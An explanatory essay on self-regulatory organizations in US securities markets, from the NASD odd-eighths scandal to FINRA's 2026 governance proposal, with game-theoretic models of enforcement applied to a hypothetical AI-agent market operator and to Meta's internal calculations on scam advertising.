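Complaints about backing away rose from 41 in 1993 to more than 4,700 in 1994. New limits on SOES had pushed its users onto another Nasdaq system, where a dealer could ignore an order. Three firms filed most of the complaints, so the NASD had some reason for caution. But it rejected any complaint about an order that the sender had cancelled within three minutes, even if the dealer had already changed its price without responding. SEC staff checked 1,616 complaints and found at least 105 that the NASD had wrongly dropped even under its own lenient criteria.

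The NASD was also lenient with dealers who reported trades late or inaccurately. Between July 1990 and June 1994 it imposed sanctions in 367 trade reporting cases, but only 34 involved a fine. Twenty of those fines were $500 or less, although its guidelines set a minimum of $1,000. A market maker that failed to renew its quotes on time was supposed to lose the right to deal in that stock for twenty days, but staff routinely waived the suspension. On one recorded call, a clerk let a trader resume dealing in Apple stock and said "we're not supposed to be doing this".

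The NASD's New York office also delayed some new SOES firms' membership applications and admitted some firms only if they accepted limits on SOES trading, including bans in some cases. Using SOES was legal, and the NASD's published rules did not allow these conditions.

Market makers had this influence largely because they sat on the committees. Between 1987 and 1994, 39 of the 49 members of the Trading Committee came from market-making firms, as did 36 of the 39 on the Market Surveillance Committee. Neither committee had anyone from a SOES firm. NASD staff needed a committee's permission to bring a disciplinary case, and industry members then judged it. A firm that lost could appeal, but the staff could not.

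The NASD could therefore enforce its rules, but it did so selectively, in favour of its most powerful members. The SOES firms were also members, and some of them may well have broken the rules. The SEC did not judge the individual cases against them.

For years, public supervision did not prevent any of this. The SEC approved the NASD's restrictions on SOES from 1988 to 1993, partly because it deferred to the NASD's expertise. It also depended on the NASD for information. In December 1994 the NASD told the SEC that spreads had narrowed under the latest restrictions, although an NASD officer had told traders the opposite in May. The NASD had also set a twenty-second delay between SOES trades when the SEC had approved fifteen seconds, and the SEC discovered this only during its investigation. In its report, the SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

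### The settlement

On August 8, 1996, the SEC (1996) censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules and federal securities law. The NASD consented without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC had strong evidence, including testimony, internal memos and thousands of hours of recorded calls by dealers, but the NASD never contested it at trial. The SEC made no findings against individual dealers.

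Instead of paying a fine, the NASD committed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance, examinations and enforcement, on top of its 1995 budget for them. It could ask the SEC to change the commitment if the sum proved unfeasible.

A committee under the former senator Warren Rudman, which the NASD had appointed in 1994, had already recommended separating regulation from the business. By the time of the settlement, the NASD had a board with a majority from outside the industry and two new subsidiaries, one to regulate members and one to run Nasdaq, an arrangement that changed again when Nasdaq later left the NASD's ownership. The settlement added further safeguards:

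- Industry committees lost their veto over disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers would preside over hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel.
- The NASD had to shield its regulatory staff from members' commercial interests and publish objective standards for admission.
- It had to build a record that followed each order from receipt to execution, and handle complaints about backing away during the trading day, so that a customer with a valid complaint could still get the trade.
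- It had to propose a rule that expressly banned dealers from coordinating quotes or retaliating against competitors, and repeal or repair the excess spread rule.

Investors had begun filing class actions the day after the first press reports, and the dealers eventually settled the combined case for roughly $1 billion, far more than the NASD had committed.

The SEC also made the convention harder to maintain, regardless of who enforced the rules. Under new order handling rules, phased in from January 1997, Nasdaq's public best prices had to include the prices dealers posted on private systems such as Instinet. Dealers could no longer offer one another an odd eighth while showing the public a quarter. Even so, Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, which suggests they still worried about what other dealers would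 think.

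## Did separating the regulator from the business remove the conflict?

Separation removed part of the conflict. The NASD sold Nasdaq in the ten years after the 1996 settlement, and the NASD's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), owns no stock exchange. But brokers still fund FINRA and sit on its board, and in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let them hold a majority of the seats.

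In its 2004 concept release, the SEC discussed the conflicts of interest a self-regulatory organization can have with its members, its own market operations, the companies it lists and any shareholders. After selling Nasdaq, the NASD no longer ran a stock market or tried to attract companies to it, but it still policed the firms that paid its fees.

### Two subsidiaries under one parent

In February 2005 the SEC (2005) published a second report on the NASD and its market, concerning the NASD's two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and Nasdaq, and a member firm called MarketXT. The firm had made wash trades, in which the same party is in effect both buyer and seller, so that a market looks busier than it is. It had also broken the net capital rules, which require a broker to hold enough liquid assets to meet its debts. Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by MarketXT but had not told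 NASD Regulation.

The employees may have been reluctant to report a firm that brought in volume, or they may have thought that policing was now another company's job. Either way, the split had put the people who saw the trades in a different organisation from the people who could punish misconduct. The even-eighths affair was an earlier and different failure, in which the NASD's own regulatory staff had heard the evidence and done nothing. Separating the staff could fix only that earlier failure.

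An agent market could have the same problem. If its operator handed enforcement to an independent body but kept sole access to the ledger, the body would depend on the operator's staff to report what they saw. It would need either direct access to the ledger or a rule requiring the operator to report suspicious trades.

### From members to shareholders

Demutualization is the conversion of an exchange owned by its members into a company owned by shareholders. Stockholm's exchange was the first to convert, in the early 1990s. London, Tokyo, Hong Kong and Toronto followed after 2000, as did the main American stock and futures exchanges. Exchanges converted partly because their members disagreed about how to respond to electronic trading. Brokers who made their living on a trading floor had little reason to vote for a system that would empty it, while outside shareholders might support one.

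Nasdaq took a slower route. It applied to become an exchange on March 15, 2001, and the SEC issued its order almost five years later (*In the Matter of the Application of The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC*, 2006). As an exchange, Nasdaq had its own legal duty to police its members, most of whom the NASD already policed. In April 2006, Nasdaq and the NASD filed a plan with the SEC to divide the work (SEC, 2006). The NASD gave up the last of its stake in Nasdaq that year.

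Regulators worried that shareholders would weaken enforcement. The SEC noted in 2004 that when an exchange lost trading to a rival, it also lost revenue for policing but had the same responsibility for supervising its members. Some observers feared that exchanges would relax their supervision to win trading back, or favour the firms that brought them the most business.

Ownership could also create a conflict. In 2001 the Pacific Exchange proposed to make ArcaEx, an electronic market, its facility for trading shares. ArcaEx owned a broker, Wave Securities, which would be a member of the exchange, so the exchange would be policing its business partner's subsidiary. The SEC approved the arrangement with conditions, and the NASD also oversaw Wave as one of its members. The operator of an agent market would have a similar conflict if it ran its own agents in that market.

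### Could shareholders make an exchange stricter?

*Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008) uses a model to conclude, contrary to the worried regulators, that a shareholder-owned exchange has more reason than a member-owned one to stop brokers from cheating customers. Reiffen worked at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and Robe worked there and at American University.

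The model has customers, brokers who trade for them, and an exchange. Customers can't see how their trades turned out, so a broker can report a worse price than the actual one and keep the difference. The exchange can investigate and fine brokers who lie, but investigations cost money, and a broker can't pay a fine larger than their wealth.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the logic. A broker sells a customer's shares for $1,000 and considers reporting $960. If nobody investigates, the lie earns the broker $40. If the exchange investigates, the broker keeps nothing and pays a fine of $60, which is all the broker has. When the exchange investigates a share *p* of such reports, the expected gain from lying is:

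40(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 40 − 100*p*

With no other incentive, the broker stays honest only if the exchange investigates at least 40% of the time. If the customer promises the broker a $20 reward for reporting the higher price, investigating 20% of the time is enough, because the broker now compares a certain $20 with an expected gain from lying of 40 − 100*p* dollars, where *p* is the probability of an investigation.

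Brokers prefer rewards with fewer investigations, since their exchange spends less and customers pay them extra to be honest. A member-owned exchange tries to raise its members' income, so it tends to favour rewards. An exchange owned by shareholders tends to favour investigation, because its shareholders get nothing from rewards paid to brokers. The need for rewards also depends on how large a fine brokers can pay. If the broker in the example could pay $160, investigating 20% of reports would be enough without any reward.

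Reiffen and Robe extend the model by letting brokers differ from one another. An exchange may then find it best to tolerate some lying, and this is more likely when its members own it.

The result depends on customers understanding that brokers are tempted to cheat, anticipating how strictly the exchange will police them, and being able to take their orders elsewhere. Under these conditions, an exchange that cuts enforcement loses business. The model also treats brokers and owners as separate groups, but former members often received shares when an exchange converted. While they kept those shares, the owners still had some interest in brokers' income.

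Stricter enforcement is expensive, so in the model an exchange would earn less in total after converting if nothing else changed. Reiffen and Robe therefore assume that exchanges convert for other reasons and that the gains from doing so exceed the extra cost of enforcement.

They also limit the claim to trade practice rules, which govern how brokers carry out customers' orders. One such rule bans front-running, which is when a broker trades for itself before filling a customer's order that will move the price. The limit is reasonable for US futures exchanges, where violations of these rules produced most enforcement cases in the decade before the paper. But it leaves out price manipulation, insider trading and breaches of the rules that keep members solvent, which may do more of their harm to people who are not the exchange's customers. People outside a sandbox economy who lose money because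 of a leak likewise have no orders to withdraw from it.

The argument is theoretical, and the empirical studies that Reiffen and Robe cite mostly measured other things. One, by Treptow, compared 156 stocks that traded both in New York and on one of twelve foreign exchanges, and found that demutualization brought higher volume and narrower spreads. Both are good for customers, but neither measures how often an exchange investigated its brokers.

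### The specialist cases

The New York Stock Exchange still belonged to its members when its next big enforcement scandal broke. Each stock had a specialist, a dealer the exchange appointed to run the auction in that stock. Specialists were supposed to match customers' orders with one another where possible, and to trade for their own accounts mainly when there was no matching order.

When one customer wanted to sell at the market price and another wanted to buy, the specialist should have paired them at, say, $20.05. Instead it could buy from the seller at $20.00, sell to the buyer at $20.10 and keep ten cents a share. A specialist could also trade ahead, taking a good price for itself while a customer's order waited.

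The SEC found that specialists had done such things repeatedly between 1999 and 2003, costing customers more than $150 million. In 2004 the seven specialist firms agreed to pay about $247 million in total to settle with the SEC and the exchange. In April 2005 the SEC sanctioned the exchange itself for failing to police them, and the exchange agreed to set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulatory work through 2011. The SEC had also censured the exchange in 1999 for failing to police its floor brokers.

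By then the exchange depended on very few firms. The number of specialist firms fell from 27 in 1999 to seven in 2002, according to the SEC, and in 2003 one of them accounted for more than 28% of all trading on the exchange. At the much smaller National Stock Exchange, a single member paid about 47% of all transaction charges that year. The SEC called this evidence anecdotal, but it thought such dependence could make a self-regulatory organization slower either to punish its largest members or to write rules that would disrupt their business.

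The exchange's chairman, Richard Grasso, resigned in September 2003 after the public learned of his pay package, worth about $140 million. The board that approved it had included heads of firms the exchange regulated. The exchange then replaced the board with independent directors and had its chief regulator report to a committee of them. It became a shareholder-owned company in 2006.

The specialist cases fit part of Reiffen and Robe's argument, because a member-owned exchange tolerated members who cheated customers. They fit poorly with its claim that customers would notice weak enforcement and leave, because in 2004 the exchange still had about 80% of the trading in its listed stocks. Perhaps customers could not see a loss of a few cents a share, or no rival could offer as many buyers and sellers. If shareholders had owned the exchange, they would have felt little pressure from those customers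 either.

### The options in 2004 and the creation of FINRA

The SEC published its concept release in November 2004, after the specialist firms had settled and before it sanctioned the exchange. The SEC asked for comments on arrangements ranging from modest reform to abolishing self-regulation. The last column of the table is an assessment of each option, not the SEC's wording.

| Option | Who would police brokers' general conduct | Who would police trading on each market | What would remain of the conflict |
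|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the existing system | Each SRO | Each SRO, with better surveillance across markets | Most of it, though independent directors and disclosure might help |
| Independent subsidiaries | A regulatory subsidiary of each SRO | The same subsidiary | The parent would still own both the market and its regulator |
| Hybrid | One SRO for all brokers | Each market | Markets would still police trading that earned them money |
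| Competing hybrid | Several SROs, among which brokers could choose | Each market | Brokers might choose the most lenient SRO |
| Universal industry self-regulator | One SRO | The same SRO | Members could still influence it |
| Universal non-industry regulator | One private body independent of the industry | The same body | Much less industry influence, but possibly less expertise |
| Direct regulation | The SEC | The SEC | No private enforcer, but the usual political and budget pressures |

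The SEC never adopted any of these by rule, nor did it finalise the governance rules it proposed alongside the release. The industry moved close to the hybrid on July 30, 2007, when the NASD merged with the parts of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm that handled member firms, enforcement and arbitration to form FINRA. Brokers that had answered to two rulebooks and two sets of examiners now mostly dealt with one of each. Exchanges kept their legal duty to police trading on their own markets.

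Many exchanges pay FINRA to do some of that policing. FINRA has no stock market of its own to protect, but these exchanges are its customers. The New York Stock Exchange hired FINRA in 2010 to watch its markets and took much of the work back in 2016. Reiffen and Robe point out that an exchange that contracts out its policing may still have a reason to underfund the contractor.

### Whom does FINRA answer to?

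The merger also changed how members voted. Previously, every firm had one vote for each contested seat on the NASD's board. Afterwards, firms voted only for seats reserved for firms of their own size, and governors from outside the industry outnumbered industry governors. Some small firms complained that they had lost control of a body they were required to join.

Hester Peirce developed this complaint in a 2015 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, before becoming an SEC commissioner. Peirce argued that FINRA was no longer really a self-regulator, because the industry did not control it, but that it also lacked the checks that apply to a government agency. Congress does not set its budget, the President does not appoint its leaders, and the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get its records. A board with a public majority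 may therefore make FINRA less responsive to brokers without making it answerable to voters.

The complaint has some force, but it understates the SEC's power over FINRA's rules and penalties. But the timing of SEC review can matter more than the formal power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process before the SEC could review the decision. An expulsion could put a broker out of business before the SEC looked at the case.

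FINRA defends itself by pointing to its consultation and expertise. In *A Year of Progress*, FINRA (2026) says that it often seeks public comment on proposed rules and changes them in response, before its board sends them to the SEC for another round of comments. One proposal, on brokers' outside business activities, drew more than 2,000 comments at the SEC. FINRA also publishes a quarterly agenda of its rulemaking.

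Public officials also support the model. At FINRA's annual conference in May 2026, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called modern markets "too complex, too fast moving and too interconnected" for government agencies to oversee alone (FINRA, 2026). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, described SROs as a very important part of the regulatory structure. These general defences of self-regulation largely do not address Peirce's point about accountability.

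FINRA seems to listen to its members. By April 2026 it had moved certain lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, begun telling firms roughly when to expect examiners, and expanded a programme that lets firms fix some problems informally. FINRA argues that this frees examiners for riskier firms and that it still monitors the others between examinations. That may well be right, but a regulator that had grown too close to its members could make the same changes and give the same reasons. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how much misconduct the longer cycle missed.

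### The 2026 proposal

According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (April 2026), the board has 22 to 25 members, with one seat for the chief executive, ten for the industry and the rest for the public. The public governors' majority is therefore small, and someone from the industry can still lead the board. In May 2026 its chairman was Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial.

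On November 2, 2026, FINRA filed a proposal to reverse the majority, and the SEC gave notice of it on November 10. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) describes the main changes:

| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted size of the board, with the chief executive | 16 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Majority | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two |
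| Longest consecutive service | Six years | Nine years |
| Audit committee | Public majority | Public majority |

The smallest board would have seven industry governors and five public governors, and the largest would have ten industry governors and nine public ones. The industry could also hold majorities on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees.

The nominating committee may matter more than a margin of one or two votes on the board. According to FINRA, the board appoints public governors from this committee's nominees. If the industry held a majority on both the board and the committee, it could decide which members of the public served alongside it. Even if it chose good candidates, it could pass over anyone it expected to be troublesome.

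FINRA argues that the new board would be more efficient, include firms of more sizes and business models, and make better use of industry expertise. Its main historical argument is that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the market-related conflicts that had helped prompt the 1996 order. It also says that existing safeguards would remain: professional staff decide on enforcement, members take no part in the independent adjudication process, and internal auditors and the SEC check FINRA's work.

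The argument about Nasdaq is partly right. The SEC wrote in 2004 that its particular concern in the 1996 case had been the regulatory staff's lack of independence from Nasdaq's market operations, and FINRA has no such operations. But market makers' seats on the NASD's committees had also been a problem. In 2004 the SEC listed members' control of an SRO's governance as a separate pressure that can discourage enforcement, and selling Nasdaq did not remove that pressure.

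The staff's control over enforcement is a stronger answer. An industry majority on FINRA's board would not by itself restore the veto over disciplinary cases that industry committees lost in 1996. The board could still influence enforcement indirectly, because it authorises proposed rules and oversees the organisation's finances and management. For example, it could reduce the number of cases against large dealers, without voting on any of them, by cutting the budget for examining those firms.

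The proposal would also address half of Peirce's complaint by giving brokers back more control over the body that regulates them, so the term "self-regulatory" would fit better. But the public would have less influence than it has now, and the SEC, which was slow to catch the NASD's failures, would have to compensate for that loss.

The proposal was still before the SEC in late November 2026. If the SEC uses its full 240 days, it could decide as late as the summer of 2027. FINRA is applying separately for relief from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board and committees. That undertaking would remain in force if the SEC approved the new rules but did not grant the relief.

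## Would an operator that earns from sandbox activity want to seal it?

An operator that earns from sandbox activity usually would not want to seal the sandbox unless leaks cost it more than sealing would. Unlike a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an ordinary platform operator rarely has a duty to enforce its own rules, so it can decide by comparing the two costs.

### The sealing condition

An operator that cares only about its own earnings will seal its market when:

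*C* + *L* < *sH* + *P*

*C* is the monthly cost of sealing, including staff, monitoring software and identity checks. *L* is the fee income the operator loses because some owners trade less, or leave, once they can't take money out. *H* is the harm an open boundary does to outsiders, and *s* is the share of that harm the operator bears, for example through lawsuits or lost goodwill. *P* is the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it in a given month. For simplicity, assume that sealing removes all of the harm and any risk of a penalty.

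In a hypothetical example, an operator charges a 2% fee on every trade. Its market handles $1,000 million of trade a month with an open boundary and $600 million with a sealed one. Sealing costs $1 million a month. Leaving the boundary open causes $15 million of harm to outsiders, and the operator bears 10% of that. Trade creates value worth 3% of its volume, which includes both the operator's fee and the traders' gain.

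| Per month (invented figures) | Open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of trade | $1,000M | $600M |
| Fees at 2% | $20M | $12M |
| Cost of sealing | $0 | $1M |
| Harm to outsiders | $15M | $0 |
| Part of the harm that the operator bears | $1.5M | $0 |
| **Operator's earnings** | **$18.5M** | **$11M** |
| Value of trade at 3% | $30M | $18M |
| **Society's gain, after harm and sealing costs** | **$15M** | **$17M** |

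The operator leaves the boundary open, although society would be $2 million a month better off if it were sealed. Sealing would cost the operator $9 million and save it $1.5 million, so it would seal the boundary only if the expected penalty for leaving it open exceeded $7.5 million a month.

The offence is worth $90 million a year to the operator, and supervisors may rarely detect it. If they have a one-in-ten chance of catching the operator in any year, the fine would have to exceed $900 million to deter it, which is almost four years of fees. An operator without that much money would go bankrupt first, so raising the fine beyond what it could pay would not deter it any further.

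The operator would also tolerate far more harm than society should. Society gains from sealing once the harm passes $13 million a month, but the operator would not seal until it passed $90 million. Making the operator bear more of the harm would narrow this gap, and at a share of 60% the operator in the example would be indifferent between sealing and not sealing. But an operator that bore all of the harm would seal too readily, once the harm passed $9 million a month, because it would ignore the $4 million a month that traders lose when volume falls.

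The result depends heavily on how much trade the operator would lose by sealing. If it lost less than 2.5% of its volume, it would seal even without the threat of a penalty. Mahoney's argument that markets profit from protecting their users could apply here, since some owners might prefer a market that outside trouble can't easily reach. Owners who only want their agents to buy computing time may hardly notice a sealed exit, but a market full of owners who joined to earn dollars could lose much more than the 40% in the example.

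### Sealing to protect fees

An operator may also want a wall to stop its own users from avoiding its fees. Suppose traders meet on the platform but pay each other elsewhere to avoid the 2% fee. If half of the $1,000 million moves off the platform this way, the operator loses $10 million a month. Game companies and app stores have faced the same problem.

Suppose also that none of this trade harms outsiders. The operator now earns $10 million a month with an open boundary and $11 million with a sealed one, so it will pay to seal even though there is nobody to protect. The trade was worth $30 million a month to society wherever the payments took place, but sealing leaves $17 million after costs. Society therefore loses $13 million a month, while the operator gains $1 million.

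Protective sealing stops money or risk from harming people outside the market, while fee-protecting sealing stops trade from escaping the operator's charges. The two can use the same software and the same wording in the terms of service. The difference lies in which leaks the operator bothers to stop. The credit market described earlier, where the operator sells credits at ten cents each and forbids owners to resell them, has examples of both:

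| Activity | Risk to outsiders | Effect on the operator | Protective enforcer | Fee-protecting enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner resells spare credits for eight cents each | Small, if such sales are rare | Loses sales at ten cents | Might tolerate it | Stops it |
| Two firms settle a trade by bank transfer to avoid the fee | Little or none | Loses the fee | Leaves it alone | Stops it |
| A dealer lends dollars against credits | Potentially large | Sells more credits, because they are now useful as security | Limits or stops it | Tolerates it |
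| The operator buys credits back for dollars and charges 5% | Potentially large | Earns a new fee | Limits it | Encourages it |

The loans are probably the best test of whether an operator wants to seal the sandbox, because they put outsiders at risk and make the operator money. An operator that pursues resellers but ignores lenders is likely protecting its fees.

Rules that protect an operator's fees can still help outsiders by accident. If nobody can resell credits, a lender can't sell the credits a borrower pledged, so it probably won't lend. But the operator has no reason to keep such a rule once it can charge for cashing out.

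### What a government's threat can change

A government can influence a private enforcer by penalizing it or by threatening to do the policing itself. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this threat mathematically, with a self-regulatory organization that polices brokers on their behalf. An agent market's operator is in a similar position if most of its income comes from a few kinds of trader.

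The set-up resembles Reiffen and Robe's later model of shareholder-owned exchanges. Brokers can report a bad result when it was good, and either investigations or rewards can keep them honest. Without a government, the model works like this:

1. The SRO decides in advance how often it will investigate and how heavily it will punish liars.
2. Customers and brokers then agree on pay. The rarer the investigations, the larger the success fee a customer has to promise.
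3. The SRO wants its members to earn as much as possible. It therefore investigates less often than customers would like, which pushes success fees up.

DeMarzo and colleagues emphasise market power. Brokers compete, but a broker can't win customers by accepting a much lower success fee, because customers would expect that broker to lie. By investigating rarely, the SRO gives its members some of the advantages of a monopoly without fixing prices.

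No broker cheats in this model, because customers pay fees high enough to keep brokers honest. When enforcement is lax, customers pay higher fees. The self-regulatory organization (SRO) still investigates to some extent, because customers with good alternatives would leave if fees rose too far.

The government changes the SRO's choice in two further steps:

4. The government sees how often the SRO investigates and decides whether to add investigations of its own. It wants customers to do as well as possible, so it makes up any shortfall.
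5. Government investigations cost more, because the government knows less about the business. Customers pay for them, and some stay away as a result. The brokers lose business as well as part of their success fees, so the SRO prefers to investigate exactly as often as the government would have done. The government then has nothing to add.

The brokers' regulator becomes stricter here without ever having to pay a fine, because the alternative is a more expensive enforcer. The same threat could work on the operator in the invented example. If a supervisor could seal the market itself and bill the operator $4 million a month, the operator would earn $8 million under the supervisor's seal and $11 million under its own. The operator would therefore seal the market voluntarily if it believed the supervisor had the staff and ledger access to carry out the threat.

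The model is less informative about people outside the market. They have no business to withdraw, so any incentive to protect them would have to come entirely from the government's threat.

Customers can also discipline a broker by taking their business away after bad results. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) warns that an SRO's investigations can displace this discipline, which leaves brokers better off and customers worse off. An agent market that advertised its own policing might similarly persuade owners to stop checking whom their agents dealt with.

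### Testing the model in a laboratory

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested the model with 168 participants in Prague in 2011. Each participant played either the self-regulatory organization or the government for ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The instructions used neutral language and did not reveal that the game was about regulation. Participants earned an average of about $19 for 50 minutes, more than four times the average hourly wage.

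In the main version, both players chose to investigate none, 32% or 67% of the bad results that brokers reported. An investigation cost the government four times as much as it cost the SRO. The players saw a table of payoffs like this one, in which the SRO's payoff comes first and the government's second:

| | Government: none | Government: 32% | Government: 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SRO: none** | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
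| **SRO: 32%** | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **SRO: 67%** | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

If the government never acted, the SRO would choose 32% and earn 17. But the government could respond after the SRO moved. If the SRO chose 32%, the government's best response would also be 32%, leaving the SRO with 10. If the SRO did nothing, the government would choose 67% and the SRO would earn 8. The SRO's best choice was therefore 67%, because the government would then stay out and the SRO would earn 11.

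At first, usually fewer than half of the pairs made the predicted choices. In the last few rounds, 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% that random choices would produce. The participants who played the government found their task easier, and by the last two rounds more than 90% of them chose the best reply. Those playing the SRO had to work out that reply in advance, and between 50% and 90% of them chose correctly, depending on the version.

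Van Koten and Ortmann concluded that the experiment supported the model, and it does, but the support is fairly narrow. People played only the SRO and the government, and the payoffs were based on the assumption that customers and brokers would behave as the theory predicts. In another version, which 48 of the participants played, the limited menu of choices changed the prediction to a low rate of investigation by both players, so results that match it do not show an SRO forestalling the government. The experiment mainly shows that many people can learn to anticipate a stricter authority when a table lists the consequences.

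Customers may prefer a lax private enforcer to a public one if public investigations are expensive enough. The government player's payoff, which reflects customers' welfare, is 7 when a lax SRO enforces alone and 6 when the government does all the enforcement.

### If the private enforcer can break its promise

The good result depends on the government seeing how strictly the SRO really polices its members. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, objects that a government can often check this only afterwards. An SRO might announce frequent investigations and then carry out few.

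The payoff table shows how this would undo the agreement. Suppose the SRO promises to investigate 67% of bad results, and the government trusts it and does nothing. The SRO can earn 17 instead of 11 by quietly investigating only 32%. A government that expects this will investigate 32% as well. The SRO then does best to stop investigating, which raises its payoff from 10 to 14, and the government responds by investigating 67%. Neither player now gains by changing its choice. The government does all the work at four times the cost, and the SRO's payoff has fallen from 11 to 8 and the government's from 13 to 6.

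In theory, the outcome is the same whether the government and the SRO choose simultaneously or the government commits first, as long as government policing alone would serve customers better than SRO policing alone. The private enforcer has to be the one that moves first and sticks to its choice.

Van Koten tested the simultaneous version with 216 participants, in sessions in 2011 and 2018. The pairs started far from the predicted outcome, in which the SRO leaves everything to the government, but 75% to 85% had reached it by the last few rounds. Participants reached this bad outcome more reliably than those in the earlier experiment had reached the good one. This may be partly because it required less foresight, since players could learn it by reacting to their partners' earlier choices.

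Van Koten's remedy is for the government to check that the SRO does what it has announced, and to punish it if it does not. This could be much less work than supervising every broker. The published version, *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (van Koten, 2021), concludes that a government may need to oversee both the SRO and its members.

American securities law already takes roughly this approach, although the SEC took years to notice that the NASD had departed from an approved rule on small trades. The operator of an agent market could break a promise even more easily. It could announce that it scans every payment for disguised cash sales, then switch the scanner off in busy months, and nobody without access to its systems would know.

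### What Meta calculated

Companies rarely publish their own version of the sealing condition, but Meta made a similar calculation about scam advertising, and Reuters obtained some of the internal documents. The first of its reports appeared on November 6, 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the prize-winning reports.

Meta also earns from activity whose costs fall mostly on other people. Although scam advertising is not a leak from a sandbox economy and many of its victims are Meta's own users, the advertisers pay Meta and those users don't.

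Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10.1% of the year's revenue. They estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. In one document they expected fines of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

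The closest thing to sealing was universal verification, which means checking the identity of every advertiser. Staff thought that Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. Their estimates, from several documents, fit the terms of the condition fairly well:

| Term | Estimate by Meta's staff |
|---|---|
| Cost of sealing (*C*) | About $2 billion to verify every advertiser |
| Lost revenue (*L*) | Up to 4.8% of total revenue, or $7.9 billion at the 2024 level |
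| Outside harm that Meta would bear (*sH*) | Up to $9.3 billion, if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' losses to scams |
| Penalty (*P*) | Fines of up to $1 billion |

Without the new liability rules, Meta faced fines of at most $1 billion, while verification would have cost as much as $9.9 billion in its first year. Meta chose not to verify. Under the liability rules, verification would have saved Meta about as much as it cost, but only if it had stopped nearly all the scams. In Meta's own tests, it reduced scam ads by up to 29%.

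According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That was roughly 4% of what the higher-risk scam ads earned in six months, and the limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more to win an ad auction, which reduced the number of scam ads but raised the income from each one that ran.

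Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Stone denied that Meta acted only when forced and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in eighteen months, and that tests of the higher auction prices had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall revenue.

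Stone's reply is partly persuasive. Meta's staff did plan to reduce the share of revenue from prohibited ads, from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027. Meta would also lose less than the full revenue from scam ads by removing them, since other advertisers would probably buy much of the vacant space. But Stone does not explain why staff compared revenue with settlements if the comparison had no influence on policy.

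Some of Meta's enforcement looked more like fee protection. In 2022, managers told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams upset advertisers and public figures and so threatened revenue. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of ordinary users' valid reports about fraudsters who messaged them. Meta was also lenient with its largest customers, much as the NASD had been with market makers. A small advertiser had to be reported for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, but some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

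Meta could enforce its rules when it wanted to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then paused the team's work and disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

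### When the penalty was large enough

Taiwan offers the clearest support for the sealing condition. In 2024 its regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply before the deadline. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. The government said investment scam ads had fallen by 96%, though it had also introduced its own scanning software and a website for reporting scams.

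But the boundary covered only Taiwan. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser there, its systems showed the same ads more often in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff recognised that the harm moved to those countries too. An agent market that closed its exits in one country could produce the same effect if agents cashed out through accounts in another.

Meta's experience in Japan is close to van Koten's problem, because the government was responding to a level of policing that it could not easily observe. Officials judged Meta by searching its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. The results soon looked much cleaner, and Japan did not require verification. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its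 platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads that staff found, but the library then made Meta's enforcement against other ads look better than it was.

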